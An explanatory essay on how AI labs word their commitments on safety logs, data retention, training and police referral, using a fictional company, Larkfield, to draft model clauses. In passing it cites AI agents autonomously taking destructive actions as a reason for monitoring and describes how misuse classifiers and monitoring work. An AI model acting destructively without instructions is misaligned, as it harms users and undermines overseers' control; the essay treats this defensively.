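A person can check eight sentences for contradictions by hand, since there are only 28 pairs to compare. A hundred sentences spread over several web pages make 4,950 pairs. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) automated the comparison for statements about collecting and sharing data.

PolicyLint first reduces each relevant sentence to four parts. "We share personal information with advertisers" becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers). The tool also records negatives and exceptions, so it treats "we do not share" as a different action from "we share".

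The tool then has to recognise when different words refer to the same data. Andow and colleagues had it learn this from the policies. A phrase such as "demographic information, such as your age and gender" shows that age and gender are types of demographic information. The tool uses many such phrases to build one hierarchy of data types and another of the organisations that receive data.

Finally, PolicyLint pairs each statement that someone collects data with each statement that someone does not. The type of data in the first statement can be the same as, narrower than or broader than the type in the second, and so can the recipient, which makes nine combinations. Andow and colleagues class five as logical contradictions. In most of these, a company denies collecting a broad type of data but says it collects a narrower one. The other four are "narrowing definitions", such as a company that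 collects personal information but not names, and these can be consistent.

Andow and colleagues ran the tool on 11,430 privacy policies of popular Android apps. It reported logical contradictions in 14.2 per cent of them, or 17.7 per cent when narrowing definitions were included. In one typical case, the developer of a recipe app denied collecting personally identifiable information, but said later in the policy it might collect email addresses. The developer did not count an email address as personally identifiable. An AI lab could do the same with "content" by deciding that a summary of a prompt is not content.

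Many contradictions had mundane causes. Andow and colleagues traced 59 contradictory policies to three templates. They also emailed the companies behind the contradictions they had confirmed, and 11 of the 244 that received the email replied. Three corrected their policies, and two of those explained that the contradictory text was left over from an earlier version. The "safety investigation" exception that remained on one Anthropic page after the company removed it from another may also be leftover text.

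The researchers checked 510 of the reported contradictions by hand and found 14 false alarms, so the precision (the share of reported problems that are real) was 97.3 per cent. They chose particular types of contradiction and started with the most popular apps, so this figure may not hold for everything the tool reports. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), Aryal, Saha and colleagues later ran PolicyLint on ten current app policies. It reported five contradictions, all in the policy of the retailer Shein, but all five were false.

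PolicyLint would also miss both contradictions in Larkfield's draft. It disregards negative statements about storing, because a company that does not store data may still collect it. "Keep" and "review" are not on its list of verbs, and it filters out contradictions about general terms such as "content". It also cannot extract purposes or conditions, and much of a logging commitment's meaning depends on them. PurPliance, a tool that Bui and colleagues published in 2021, does extract purposes. In their tests, this and other changes raised precision from an earlier method's 19 per cent to 95 per cent, and the share of real contradictions found from 10 to 50 per cent.

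### Language models as checkers

A language model is the obvious tool for a drafter today because it can compare sentences without a fixed list of verbs. Aryal and colleagues gave the same ten policies to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models found far more real contradictions than PolicyLint, but their best precision was 26.3 per cent, so about three in four reported contradictions were false. The researchers counted borderline cases as false, which lowers the precision somewhat. Both models were current in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

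A lab checking its own pages can tolerate this error rate. If a model reports twenty contradictions and five are real, an editor can dismiss the other fifteen in an afternoon. Missed contradictions are a bigger worry, and Aryal and colleagues could not count them because they had no complete list of the contradictions in the ten policies.

Brackin's system extracts promises and practices from a policy and pairs those that seem related. To reduce false alarms, it reports a contradiction only if at least two of three models agree. It looks for pragmatic contradictions, such as when a company promises not to sell personal information but elsewhere describes giving identifiers to advertising partners. It found at least one in 15 of 123 policies collected in 2026 (12.2 per cent) and in 42 of 115 collected in 2015 (36.5 per cent). Brackin used different filters on the two sets, so the lower rate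 in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that policies have improved.

When Brackin repeated the analysis seven months later with different models, the rate for the 2026 policies was 13.0 per cent. This suggests the method is stable, but different models may share the same mistakes. The method's precision is unknown because nobody has compared its verdicts with those of human experts. Brackin calls his rates lower bounds because the filters discard many pairs, but that holds only if most of the contradictions the models confirmed are real.

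Models are particularly unreliable at judging what a document leaves out. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein tested several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on their 64 questions. The models beat random guessing overall, but some did worse than chance on certain questions, apparently because they answered "not applicable" or "does not disclose" far too often. A drafter who asks a model what a commitment leaves out should therefore search the linked documents before accepting the answer.

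### The privacy policies of AI developers

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly the May 2025 versions. They read the documents by hand because they did not trust language models to be accurate. They mainly studied how the companies use consumers' chats for training, so the results may not apply to business terms for safety logs, but the companies and some of the drafting habits are the same.

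The researchers asked whether each of the six companies trained its models on each of eight sources of data, including uploaded documents and user feedback. They recorded 22 of the 48 answers as "Not Specified", meaning that the company did not address the question or did so ambiguously. All eight of Amazon's answers were "Not Specified".

The answers that did exist were scattered. To learn how OpenAI handled chats, the researchers needed its main privacy policy, a data processing addendum and four help pages. King and colleagues add that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the subsidiary ones. That matters for documents like Anthropic's retention page, which the company rewrote without noting what had changed.

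Reasons for keeping data indefinitely were often vague. Meta, for example, reserved the right to keep information as long as it needed to "protect our or other's interests", a condition that may never end. King and colleagues report that all six developers appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for trust and safety investigations or quality checks, but their summary table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Both statements can be true if "some" refers to small categories such as flagged chats, but even careful researchers describing unclear policies left readers to work that out.

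*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that roughly three quarters of the sentences in AI providers' policies contain at least one obfuscating word, such as "might" or "sometimes". The policies were vaguer than those for software in general, although vagueness fell slightly after 2023. This measure counts words, so it includes harmless uses along with serious ones. The paper also notes that companies may reduce vagueness by adding technical terms and descriptions, which makes a policy harder to read. The typical AI policy already required a university reading level.

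### Leaving room for unforeseen threats

A lab's lawyers might reply that some vagueness is necessary because nobody can list attacks that do not exist yet. If Larkfield promised to keep content only for four named kinds of attack, it would have to delete evidence of a fifth, and attackers would know which four to avoid.

This is a good reason to leave open what kind of threat justifies keeping a request, but it does not justify the rest of Larkfield's vague wording. The company already knows which managers can approve access and whether it wants to use customers' prompts for product development, even though it may not know what the next attack will look like. It can also choose a maximum storage period in advance, although a fixed maximum might be too short for a long investigation.

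Vague wording also varies in how demanding it is. "Where necessary" leaves the decision to Larkfield because the sentence doesn't state what the content must be necessary for. OpenAI's "reasonably necessary" exception is vague too, but it states a purpose, protection from harm.

Pressure for clear wording can also lead a company to promise less. Brackin warns of "commitment avoidance", in which a company escapes contradictions by promising very little. For example, "We keep every prompt forever and use it for anything we like" is complete, consistent and free of vague terms, but it sets no limit on how the company uses prompts. If Larkfield's managers rewarded its lawyers only for a low vagueness score, the lawyers could improve the score fastest by deleting promises.

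### Legal meaning and actual conduct

None of these methods determines what a court would decide. Survey readers judge whether a phrase sounds clear, but a court also considers the surrounding documents and the applicable law. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein stress that legal default rules can apply where a policy doesn't address an issue, so Larkfield may have duties concerning classifier scores even though it wrote nothing about them.

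Even clear wording may not be binding. In *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, Kar and Yu (2025) propose a method for distinguishing policy text that adds enforceable terms to a contract from mere boilerplate. Larkfield could fix all the vague and contradictory wording in its draft and still face a dispute over whether it had agreed to any enforceable terms.

Consistent text also doesn't prove that a company behaves as it describes. Bui and colleagues used PurPliance to compare the privacy policies of about 23,100 Android apps with the data the apps sent over the network. They reported contradictions within 18.14 per cent of the policies, but mismatches between policy and data flows in 69.66 per cent of the apps. The researchers could make that comparison because they could record the traffic leaving the phone. Outsiders can't observe a lab's servers in this way.

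## Defining the data covered and its permitted uses

Larkfield's draft uses the phrase "stored content" four times without defining it. The draft's limits on deletion, use, access and sharing all depend on that phrase, so a narrow reading of "content" would weaken all four. "Safety purposes" needs a definition just as much, because it is the draft's only limit on what Larkfield does with the data.

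### Content, metadata and derived data

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for businesses, defines "Customer Content" as the customer's inputs and the model's outputs. Anthropic promises not to train models on Customer Content and treats it as the customer's confidential information. The definition does not mention derived data, which is anything produced from the original text, such as a summary, a reviewer's note or a classifier score. A customer could reasonably argue that a close summary of a secret is still confidential, but the argument is much weaker for a score.

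OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), in its February 2024 version, covered only personal data, so it did not cover confidential source code that contained no personal data. It also let OpenAI improve its systems with information derived from customer data, once OpenAI had de-identified or aggregated that information so that it no longer identified a person or the customer. The narrow scope is normal because such addenda exist to satisfy privacy law, but they are the wrong documents to rely on for protecting trade secrets.

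Some derived data can reveal what the original text said. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Nobody can reverse it directly, but someone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and software can sometimes reconstruct much of the text from it.

Formatting instructions can contain sensitive information. Anthropic's developer documentation, *API and data retention*, says the company caches a customer's JSON schema, a template for the layout of an answer, for up to 24 hours after its last use, even under zero data retention (ZDR). It warns healthcare customers not to put patient information in the schema's field names, because the cached copy lacks the protections that prompts get.

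The definition also needs to address metadata separately. If a ZDR customer turns on metrics for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ZDR does not cover the usage statistics. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask separately about logs, metadata, telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running) and safety signals.

### Models, products and companies

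A list of covered models suits a rule that makes a lab store more data, because customers need to know when the rule applies to them. Anthropic's developer documentation, for example, names all six models under its thirty-day rule. A limit on how the lab uses data should cover every model by default. Otherwise, data from each new model would be unprotected until someone updated the list.

Product features are easier to overlook. If a developer at a ZDR customer uses a feature that ZDR doesn't cover, such as running code on Anthropic's servers, the request usually succeeds, and the developer may not realize that it falls outside the company's privacy arrangement. Anthropic handles this better for customers under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, because its API rejects most requests that use an uncovered feature. Anthropic could offer the same setting to all customers.

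The word "we" also needs a definition. In Anthropic's commercial terms, "Anthropic" means an Irish company for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and a US company for everyone else. Read literally, the promise not to train on a German customer's data binds only the Irish company. The confidentiality clause narrows this gap by allowing a company to share information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it, and by making that company responsible for what they do. If the US company receives a prompt as the Irish company's agent, the Irish company is responsible for any misuse. Naming affiliates in the training promise would make it unnecessary to rely on the confidentiality clause.

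Which company is in charge of the data can depend on whether a customer buys the model directly from its developer or through a cloud reseller. Privacy law calls a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf a processor.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Processor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Amazon: Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon: Bedrock | Amazon |
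| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

A company that tells its lawyers "we get Claude through Amazon" has therefore not told them whose promises to read.

### Open purposes and closed lists

Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models "to support our safety work". This purpose is open-ended because the company decides what counts as safety work. A closed list specifies each permitted use and prohibits all others.

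Anthropic's description of EFS, which it had begun to offer by December 2026, is close to a closed list but leaves room for other uses. Anthropic wrote in September that EFS monitors traffic for serious misuse, "including" efforts to build cyberattack or bioweapon capabilities and possibly stolen or leaked credentials. The word "including" keeps the list open. Anthropic's commercial terms specify that "including" and "for example" are not limiting, so a customer who wants a closed list under that contract needs the word "only".

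European law has a similar principle, purpose limitation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a description that is usually too vague without more detail, and "safety work" is at least as broad.

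The GDPR cannot replace a closed list, because it protects only personal data and permits new uses that are compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility depends on factors including the link between the original and new purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. Scientific research counts as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place, and a lab might argue that its safety research qualifies.

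The GDPR also distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which may act only on the controller's instructions. A business customer is normally the controller and the lab is the processor. If the lab starts choosing its own purposes for the data, it becomes a controller for that use and takes on additional legal duties. OpenAI's 2024 addendum dealt with this by describing the service broadly, so that providing and supporting it included "insights, reporting, analytics, and platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring". Customers who signed the addendum agreed to all of these uses together.

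The two approaches give different answers for uses on the edge of safety:

| Proposed use | Under "safety purposes" | Under a well-drafted closed list |
|---|---|---|
| Train a misuse classifier | Allowed | Allowed if the customer agrees |
| Train the main model to refuse | Arguably allowed | Not allowed |
| Detect attempts to copy the model | Allowed if the lab counts copying as a danger | Allowed, without reading content |
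| Enforce regional bans | Unclear | Allowed, from account metadata only |
| Measure product use | Not allowed, unless the lab calls it a study of safe use | Not allowed |
| Report a user to the police | Allowed on any suspicion | Allowed above a stated threshold |

Copying of the model is a difficult case because the lab has a strong commercial interest in preventing it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article published by DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about distillation and "building cutting-edge AI". An engineer doing ordinary research at a rival company could trigger a flag, and the reviewer might then read the rival's plans. Larkfield can avoid this by looking for automated collection of outputs on a scale that suggests training. Request volumes, timing and links between accounts reveal much of that without anyone reading a prompt, although someone who collected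 outputs in small amounts over a long period would be harder to catch.

Enforcing regional bans takes even less data. Anthropic requires customers to follow its policy on supported countries, and a lab can check most cases from billing details and network addresses. If Larkfield uses only those, it has no reason to build a classifier that flags every prompt in Mandarin, though it will miss some people who disguise their location.

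A count of blocked requests in each industry can serve both safety and product measurement, because it helps a safety team find attacks and a sales team find customers. Larkfield therefore has to restrict how people use the count as well as who can open it. Such a rule should prevent mistakes like Twitter's use of phone numbers collected for account security to target advertising.

### When a lab should tell the police

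Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that its automated system had detected the school shooter's ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken its usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* quotes that threshold as "an imminent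 and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police with information about the user (Q107, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*). Later that month, the company said it would have flagged the user's messages to police under policy changes made since the ban (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026).

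More logging would probably not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case. Eight months before the attack, OpenAI already had a flag, and reviewers were considering a referral. The referral threshold decided the outcome, and a clause that only allowed referrals would have left the decision to the same people. A threshold that requires "imminent" violence is hard to meet when someone describes violence without giving a date, as may well happen months in advance. Without that requirement, a lab will also report some people who were writing fiction or venting. The case became public because people died, so it can't be used to estimate how many mistaken reports a lower threshold would produce.

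Anthropic reserves much wider discretion. In its policy on personal data and model training, Anthropic allows itself to disclose data to police or other third parties on a "good-faith belief" that disclosure is reasonably necessary. The permitted reasons include preventing serious harm to people, but also preventing harm to property, addressing any illegal activity and enforcing Anthropic's own terms.

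Anthropic's business contract is stricter. Anthropic may disclose a customer's confidential information when the law or a court order requires it, and must normally notify the customer. The confidentiality clause has no express exception for voluntarily warning someone about a customer's user. Other documents incorporated into the contract might contain one, but reviewers who think a life is at risk should not have to search for it.

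### What "no training" can mean

Anthropic has worded its promise not to train on business customers' data in several ways. The June launch announcement ruled out training "new Claude models". In the developer documentation, Anthropic promises never to use retained data for "model training" without express permission. The commercial terms cover the widest range of models, since they rule out training "models" of any kind on Customer Content.

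Read literally, the commercial terms prohibit Anthropic from training a misuse classifier on a business customer's prompts, because a classifier is a model. The June wording would have allowed this. The drafters may have been thinking only of Claude, but if they also meant to cover classifiers, Anthropic's safety team cannot use some of its best examples of real attacks to train them.

Business customers can also permit training on their data without much thought. Anthropic says on a help page that it may train on material a customer explicitly reports, for example with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or shares through its Development Partner Program. An employee who clicks "thumbs down" on a bad answer could allow training on a conversation that their company's lawyers believed was protected.

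The promise must also cover every stage of training, because a lab could call only the first stage "training" and describe the rest as tuning or safety work. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and people's ratings to make the model more helpful and safer. Anthropic writes in its policy on personal data that it also uses its training material to build tools that spot harmful content and to test models against fixed sets of questions.

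Customers' data can also influence a model that never processes the original text.

A lab could have one model rewrite 10,000 flagged prompts as new examples with different names and details, then train another model on those examples. It could say it had not trained on customers' inputs, even though the examples might still contain a customer's secret manufacturing method.

A reward model scores answers during post-training, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. If the lab trains the reward model on customers' prompts, the main model indirectly learns from those prompts. A misuse classifier can have the same effect if the lab penalises the main model for answers the classifier flags. Permission to train a classifier on customers' prompts can therefore also allow the lab to train the main model on them indirectly.

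**Evaluations.** Suppose Larkfield turns customers' prompts into a test and uses it to choose the best of 16 candidate models, none of which was trained on those prompts. Choosing one of 16 models conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about the prompts. A hundred such choices convey at most 400 bits, enough for about 50 characters of plain text, so selection alone can't teach a model a customer's source code. Larkfield would still benefit commercially from choosing the model that does its customers' work best. And if its engineers read the questions that a model failed and wrote new training examples to match, far more information about the prompts could reach the model.

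### Flagged chats in consumer accounts

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in. In August 2025, the company announced that it would train on them unless users opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It gave existing users until 8 October to decide (Anthropic, 2025).

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company can train on flagged chats even if the user has opted out, and the exception is loosely worded. It covers material "flagged for safety review to improve our ability to detect harmful content", enforce the company's policies or "advance our safety research". These aims could limit what Anthropic trains models to do, or they could merely explain why it reviews flagged chats, in which case the terms state no limit on the training.

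Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, a help page for consumers, gives a narrower and much more reassuring description than the company's policy on personal data. The help page mentions training models "for use by our Safeguards team", which sounds like misuse classifiers. But the policy lists flagged inputs and outputs among the sources for training Claude. Under the policy, Anthropic may use personal information from any of those sources at each stage of training, including pre-training, and may reuse the material for newer models.

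An older, undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* was more specific. It said that Anthropic separated flagged text from the user's ID and then trained its safety classifiers and "internal generative models" on that text. Anthropic could reconnect the text to the user to enforce its rules.

The exception for flagged chats remains in force, since Anthropic's June 2026 revision of its privacy policy left the wording unchanged (ConductAtlas, 2026). Business customers' contracts contain no matching exception. The policy on personal data refers to flagged content without limiting this to consumers, but the specific promise in the contract should prevail over the policy's general description.

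This exception is justified for training a misuse classifier, because attackers who could opt out could withdraw the examples most useful for training it. That reason does not justify putting the chat of someone who triggered a false alarm into the pre-training data for the next Claude.

### Larkfield's new clauses

Larkfield can now replace its sentences about safety purposes, third parties and contractors. The new clauses apply to business accounts but do not cover storage periods, which are handled separately.

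> **Data.** The "safety log" is all content, metadata and derived data that Larkfield stores to detect or investigate misuse of its models or dangerous behaviour by them. Content means prompts, outputs, files and data exchanged with tools. Metadata means account, billing, network and usage records. Derived data means anything that people or software produce from content or metadata, through any number of steps, even if it no longer identifies the customer. It excludes trained misuse classifiers and statistics that combine data from at least 50 customers. Larkfield stores content only for the purposes above or when the customer asks it to save something.

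The definition depends on where data came from, so Larkfield cannot avoid it by summarising a summary or removing names. Under the last sentence, the company cannot keep a second copy "for debugging" and claim that it is not part of the safety log. The exception for statistics lets Larkfield publish how many attacks it has stopped. The figure of 50 is a judgment, and a few very large customers could still dominate such a total. Without the exception for classifiers, a classifier would be derived data, and Larkfield might have to delete it along with the prompts it was trained on.

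> **Products and companies.** These rules cover every model and product that Larkfield offers to businesses, including previews. They bind Larkfield, all companies under common control with it, and their contractors. If a cloud company holds the safety log, Larkfield will name that company in the order form and follow these rules for any data Larkfield receives.

In the old draft, Larkfield promised not to share content with third parties, but the draft also mentioned contractors. Under the new clause, Larkfield acknowledges that contractors see data and is responsible for them. It makes promises only about what it controls, which excludes how Amazon or Google will behave under their own contracts.

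> **Uses.** Larkfield will use the safety log only to:
>
> - detect and investigate cyberattacks, weapons development, child sexual exploitation, fraud, threats of violence, stolen accounts and harmful actions that a model takes without instructions
> - find and correct mistaken flags
> - train and test misuse classifiers, using content only from customers that have agreed to this
> - detect the mass collection of outputs to train another model, using metadata and classifier scores
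> - enforce its published list of supported countries, using metadata
> - warn the police or use its emergency powers, as set out below
> - obey the law.

The clause replaces "generally" with "only", so any other use of the data breaks the promise. It excludes classifier scores from country enforcement because a score could simply reflect which language someone used. Larkfield will get fewer useful examples by requiring consent for classifier training, but many customers who fear losing trade secrets would otherwise refuse the whole arrangement.

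> **Training.** Larkfield will not use the safety log to train, test or choose between models other than misuse classifiers at any stage. This ban covers training reward models and training on rewritten or synthetic data derived from the log. Larkfield will use its misuse classifiers and their scores only to monitor use of its services, never to train another model.

This clause names and prohibits the indirect routes. It also prevents Larkfield from using customers' prompts to train its main model to refuse, which is a real loss for safety. The company can train on attacks written by its own testers instead, though they may miss some that real attackers would try.

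> **Police.** Larkfield will warn the police if two trained reviewers agree that content shows a credible risk of death or serious injury. It will not otherwise volunteer content to them. It will record its reasons, disclose only what the police need to act, and tell the customer unless that would endanger someone or break the law.

The clause omits "imminent" and uses "will" instead of "may", so managers cannot decide against a warning once the reviewers agree. This increases Larkfield's legal risk, because a victim's family could point to a duty it failed to perform. Requiring two reviewers should reduce mistaken reports but could delay an urgent one.

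### An emergency clause for unlisted threats

Larkfield's closed list names kinds of harm without revealing how the company detects them, so the earlier objection that attackers would know what to avoid is weak here. Someone who steals accounts learns little from reading that Larkfield looks for stolen accounts. Anthropic evidently considered this much disclosure acceptable when it announced what EFS monitors. Publishing the volume of requests that triggers a review would help attackers more, but the clause does not require it.

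The objection that nobody can list every future threat is stronger. In its September announcement, Anthropic cited agents "autonomously engaging in destructive behavior" as a reason for monitoring. A list that covered only what users do wrong would not have allowed an investigation of the model itself. Larkfield has included that danger, but it will eventually meet one that it left out. It could return to an open purpose, or it could add a narrow power:

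> **Emergency use.** If no listed use covers a serious threat to people or computer systems, Larkfield may use the safety log for up to 14 days, renewable once, to investigate and stop the threat. Its heads of safety and legal affairs must first sign a record of the threat, the data needed and why no listed use applies. Larkfield will log all access and will not train any model under this power. Within 60 days of the start of the emergency use, it will notify the customers whose data it used and publish a description of the threat, leaving out details that would help attackers.

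The team can start work the same day, which answers most of the objection. After 28 days, Larkfield must stop or add the threat to its list through its normal process for changing the commitment. That deadline may be too short for a slow campaign. A customer who receives a notice could also be the attacker. The 60-day limit gives Larkfield some time to act before the notice goes out, but the notice would harm a longer investigation.

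The power could also become routine. If Larkfield used it six times a year for the same threat, its published descriptions would show that the list needed changing. Under "safety purposes", Larkfield could do the same work without leaving a public record. The two signatures protect the customer less than the disclosure does, because both signers work for Larkfield, and the customer learns of a bad decision only after the company has used the data.

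## Setting the retention period and its exceptions

Larkfield's new clauses define the safety log and limit its uses, but the only time limit is still the one in the old draft: "We delete stored content after 30 days or when you close your account." Removing "or when you close your account" fixes the ambiguity. Larkfield still has to decide when the 30 days begin, which copies the deadline covers and what can extend it.

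### When the period starts

Anthropic deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs within thirty days "of receipt or generation". This deadline is clear for a single question but less clear for a conversation. A model reached through an API usually has no memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every new message. If an engineer continues one conversation for sixty days, its opening message is sent again on day 60, and Anthropic may hold a copy until day 90. This is consistent with the commitment, but a customer who counts thirty days from the first message will expect deletion too early.

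Some retention periods start only when the customer deletes something. In its consumer apps, Anthropic counts thirty days from when a user deletes a chat. OpenAI does the same for objects in its Assistants API, and keeps them indefinitely if the customer never deletes them. A period that restarts with each use may also never end. For example, Anthropic's message threads feature holds a conversation in memory until an hour after its last use, so a program that uses the conversation every fifty minutes could keep it there for months.

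The time of receipt or generation is the better starting point for a safety log's retention period, because neither side can postpone it. Summaries and scores should keep the original text's date. Otherwise a lab could summarise a prompt on day 29 and start another thirty-day period.

### Minimum and maximum periods

Anthropic keeps traffic on its covered models for "at least 30 days". For two of those models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the period on Amazon's cloud as "up to 30 days". Read literally, the two statements agree only if traffic is deleted at exactly 30 days. Anthropic also allows itself to keep flagged content longer on every platform, while AWS says flagged traffic may be reviewed by humans but doesn't mention a longer retention period. AWS's figure probably applies to its customers, since Amazon is the processor there, but a careful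 buyer would confirm this.

OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching clearly distinguishes minimum from maximum retention. For its newer models, customers can set a minimum lifetime for a cached prompt, but OpenAI warns that this setting does not control the maximum, which is 24 hours.

A promise to protect privacy needs a maximum retention period, such as "up to 30 days". A lab could meet that limit by deleting everything after an hour, so a promise to keep enough evidence to investigate attacks needs a minimum period. Larkfield can promise both if it sets the maximum a few days longer than the minimum, which gives deletion time to finish.

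Temporary arrangements need end dates as well. AWS offers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to customers eligible for EFS until 31 December 2026, after which the thirty-day rule returns. Anthropic's own offer of ZDR lasts until EFS is ready, so compliance officers have no fixed date to plan around.

### Backups, caches and other copies

Suppose Larkfield deletes a prompt from its main database on day 30 but keeps each nightly backup for ninety days. The last backup that contains the prompt dates from day 30, so the prompt survives until day 120. Anthropic promises to delete chats from its "back-end storage systems" within thirty days, but a reader cannot tell whether those systems include backups.

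Larkfield can keep backups for a shorter time, or publish a second, later deletion date for them. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts that an organisation may be unable to overwrite a backup immediately, as long as it puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. Larkfield could also destroy the backup's encryption key. Whichever method it chooses, restoring an old backup can bring back deleted prompts, so Larkfield also needs a list of past deletions to repeat after every restoration. The list should contain ID numbers and no text.

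Caches are a smaller problem. To save computation, a lab may store the numbers a model produces while reading a prompt. OpenAI may keep these encrypted on its processors for up to 24 hours, well within a thirty-day limit. Caches matter mainly to ZDR customers, who may expect nothing to remain.

Copies kept for the customer can last much longer than the safety log. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a company's compliance staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Anthropic says the transcripts this API captures from apps on employees' computers, such as Claude Code, last six years unless the company has set a different period. Sessions under ZDR are exempt. A manager who knows only the thirty-day rule might not expect a court to demand a five-year-old transcript. A lab should therefore list these copies next to its safety retention period.

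### The evidence for thirty days

Anthropic argued in September that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time" so that its systems can compare activity across dates and accounts. It did not explain why that period should be thirty days rather than ten or ninety. Moving the logs to customers' own storage does not explain the choice either, and The Stack reported in August that the thirty-day policy was likely to remain after the move.

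Some attacks end so quickly that a week of logs would cover them. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another operation collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

In a longer case from the same report, an attacker used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. If the owner had noticed only at the end, a seven-day log would have held the last third of the activity. A thirty-day log would have held all of it, and the lab would have had about nine days to copy the evidence before the earliest requests started being deleted.

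Figures from ordinary network security support the same conclusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11. A two-week log would therefore have lost the record of the first day in about half of those cases by the time anyone noticed. The comparison is rough because these intruders were inside company networks and were not necessarily using AI. Mandiant also found that espionage groups try to stay hidden for as long as possible, and a thirty-day log would often be too short to cover their intrusions.

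Anthropic's contractors worked without biology classifiers for eleven months, which supports a longer retention period. With a thirty-day log, the company could have checked only roughly the last twelve million of the 133 million exchanges. But according to ai.rud.is's summary of the company's reasoning, meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks, so a month of logs should contain part of a serious attempt still under way.

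However, a ninety-day log holds three times as much text as a thirty-day log that could be stolen or demanded by a court. On the public evidence, thirty days looks defensible and seven looks too short, but nobody has published a comparison of retention periods that would settle the question.

A lab could make that comparison itself. It would take its confirmed cases, hide all records older than 7 days, run its detection systems again and count the cases they miss, then repeat this with 14 and 21 days. This would show whether the period could be shorter, but not the benefit of a longer one, because a lab that deletes at 30 days never discovers the campaigns that only a 90-day log would reveal. To study those campaigns, it would need longer logs from customers who had agreed to provide them.

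### Why "rare" needs a number

Anthropic describes keeping data past thirty days as "rare". Whether that is reassuring depends on how many requests its classifiers flag. Suppose a lab receives a million requests a day, deletes ordinary ones after thirty days and keeps flagged ones for two years. Its ordinary store holds 30 million requests. The number of flagged requests older than thirty days eventually levels off at:

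requests per day × share flagged × (730 − 30)

If the classifiers flag 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 requests a day, the result is 3.5 million.

| Share flagged | Flagged requests older than 30 days | As a share of the 30-day store |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 70,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 700,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 3.5 million | 12% |
| 1% | 7 million | 23% |
| 5% | 35 million | 117% |

If more than about 4.3 per cent of requests are flagged, the lab holds more old flagged requests than it holds requests of all kinds in its thirty-day store. Someone could still call flagged requests rare at 5 per cent, which is above that threshold.

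Individual customers also differ greatly from the average. A security company that tests its clients' networks might send 10,000 requests a day and have 20 per cent of them flagged. After two years, the lab would hold 1.4 million flagged requests from that company that were more than thirty days old, nearly five times the 300,000 requests from the company in the lab's thirty-day store.

Customers can't work out how much text a lab keeps from its flag rate alone, because they also need to know how much it keeps after each flag. Anthropic's developer documentation says that if a "chat or session" is flagged, the company may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years, which could mean the whole session. If each of the 5,000 daily flags fell in a different session of forty requests, the lab would keep 200,000 requests a day, and the old store would grow to 140 million requests. Real flags tend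 to cluster in the same sessions, so the actual figure would be lower.

### Flagged content and open investigations

Anthropic normally keeps flagged text for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR or special arrangements for health data. It may keep the text longer, since its business page states that "in all cases" the company may keep chats as the law requires or "as necessary to combat violations" of its usage policy.

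Anthropic keeps the classifier scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, but it is less clear how long it keeps other scores. An older help page said the company kept classification scores for seven years "for all products", whether or not it had flagged the chat. The current wording covers only flagged chats and gives no period for the rest. Anthropic may now delete those scores sooner, or it may no longer publish the period. At a million requests a day, seven years of scores would come to about 2.6 billion records.

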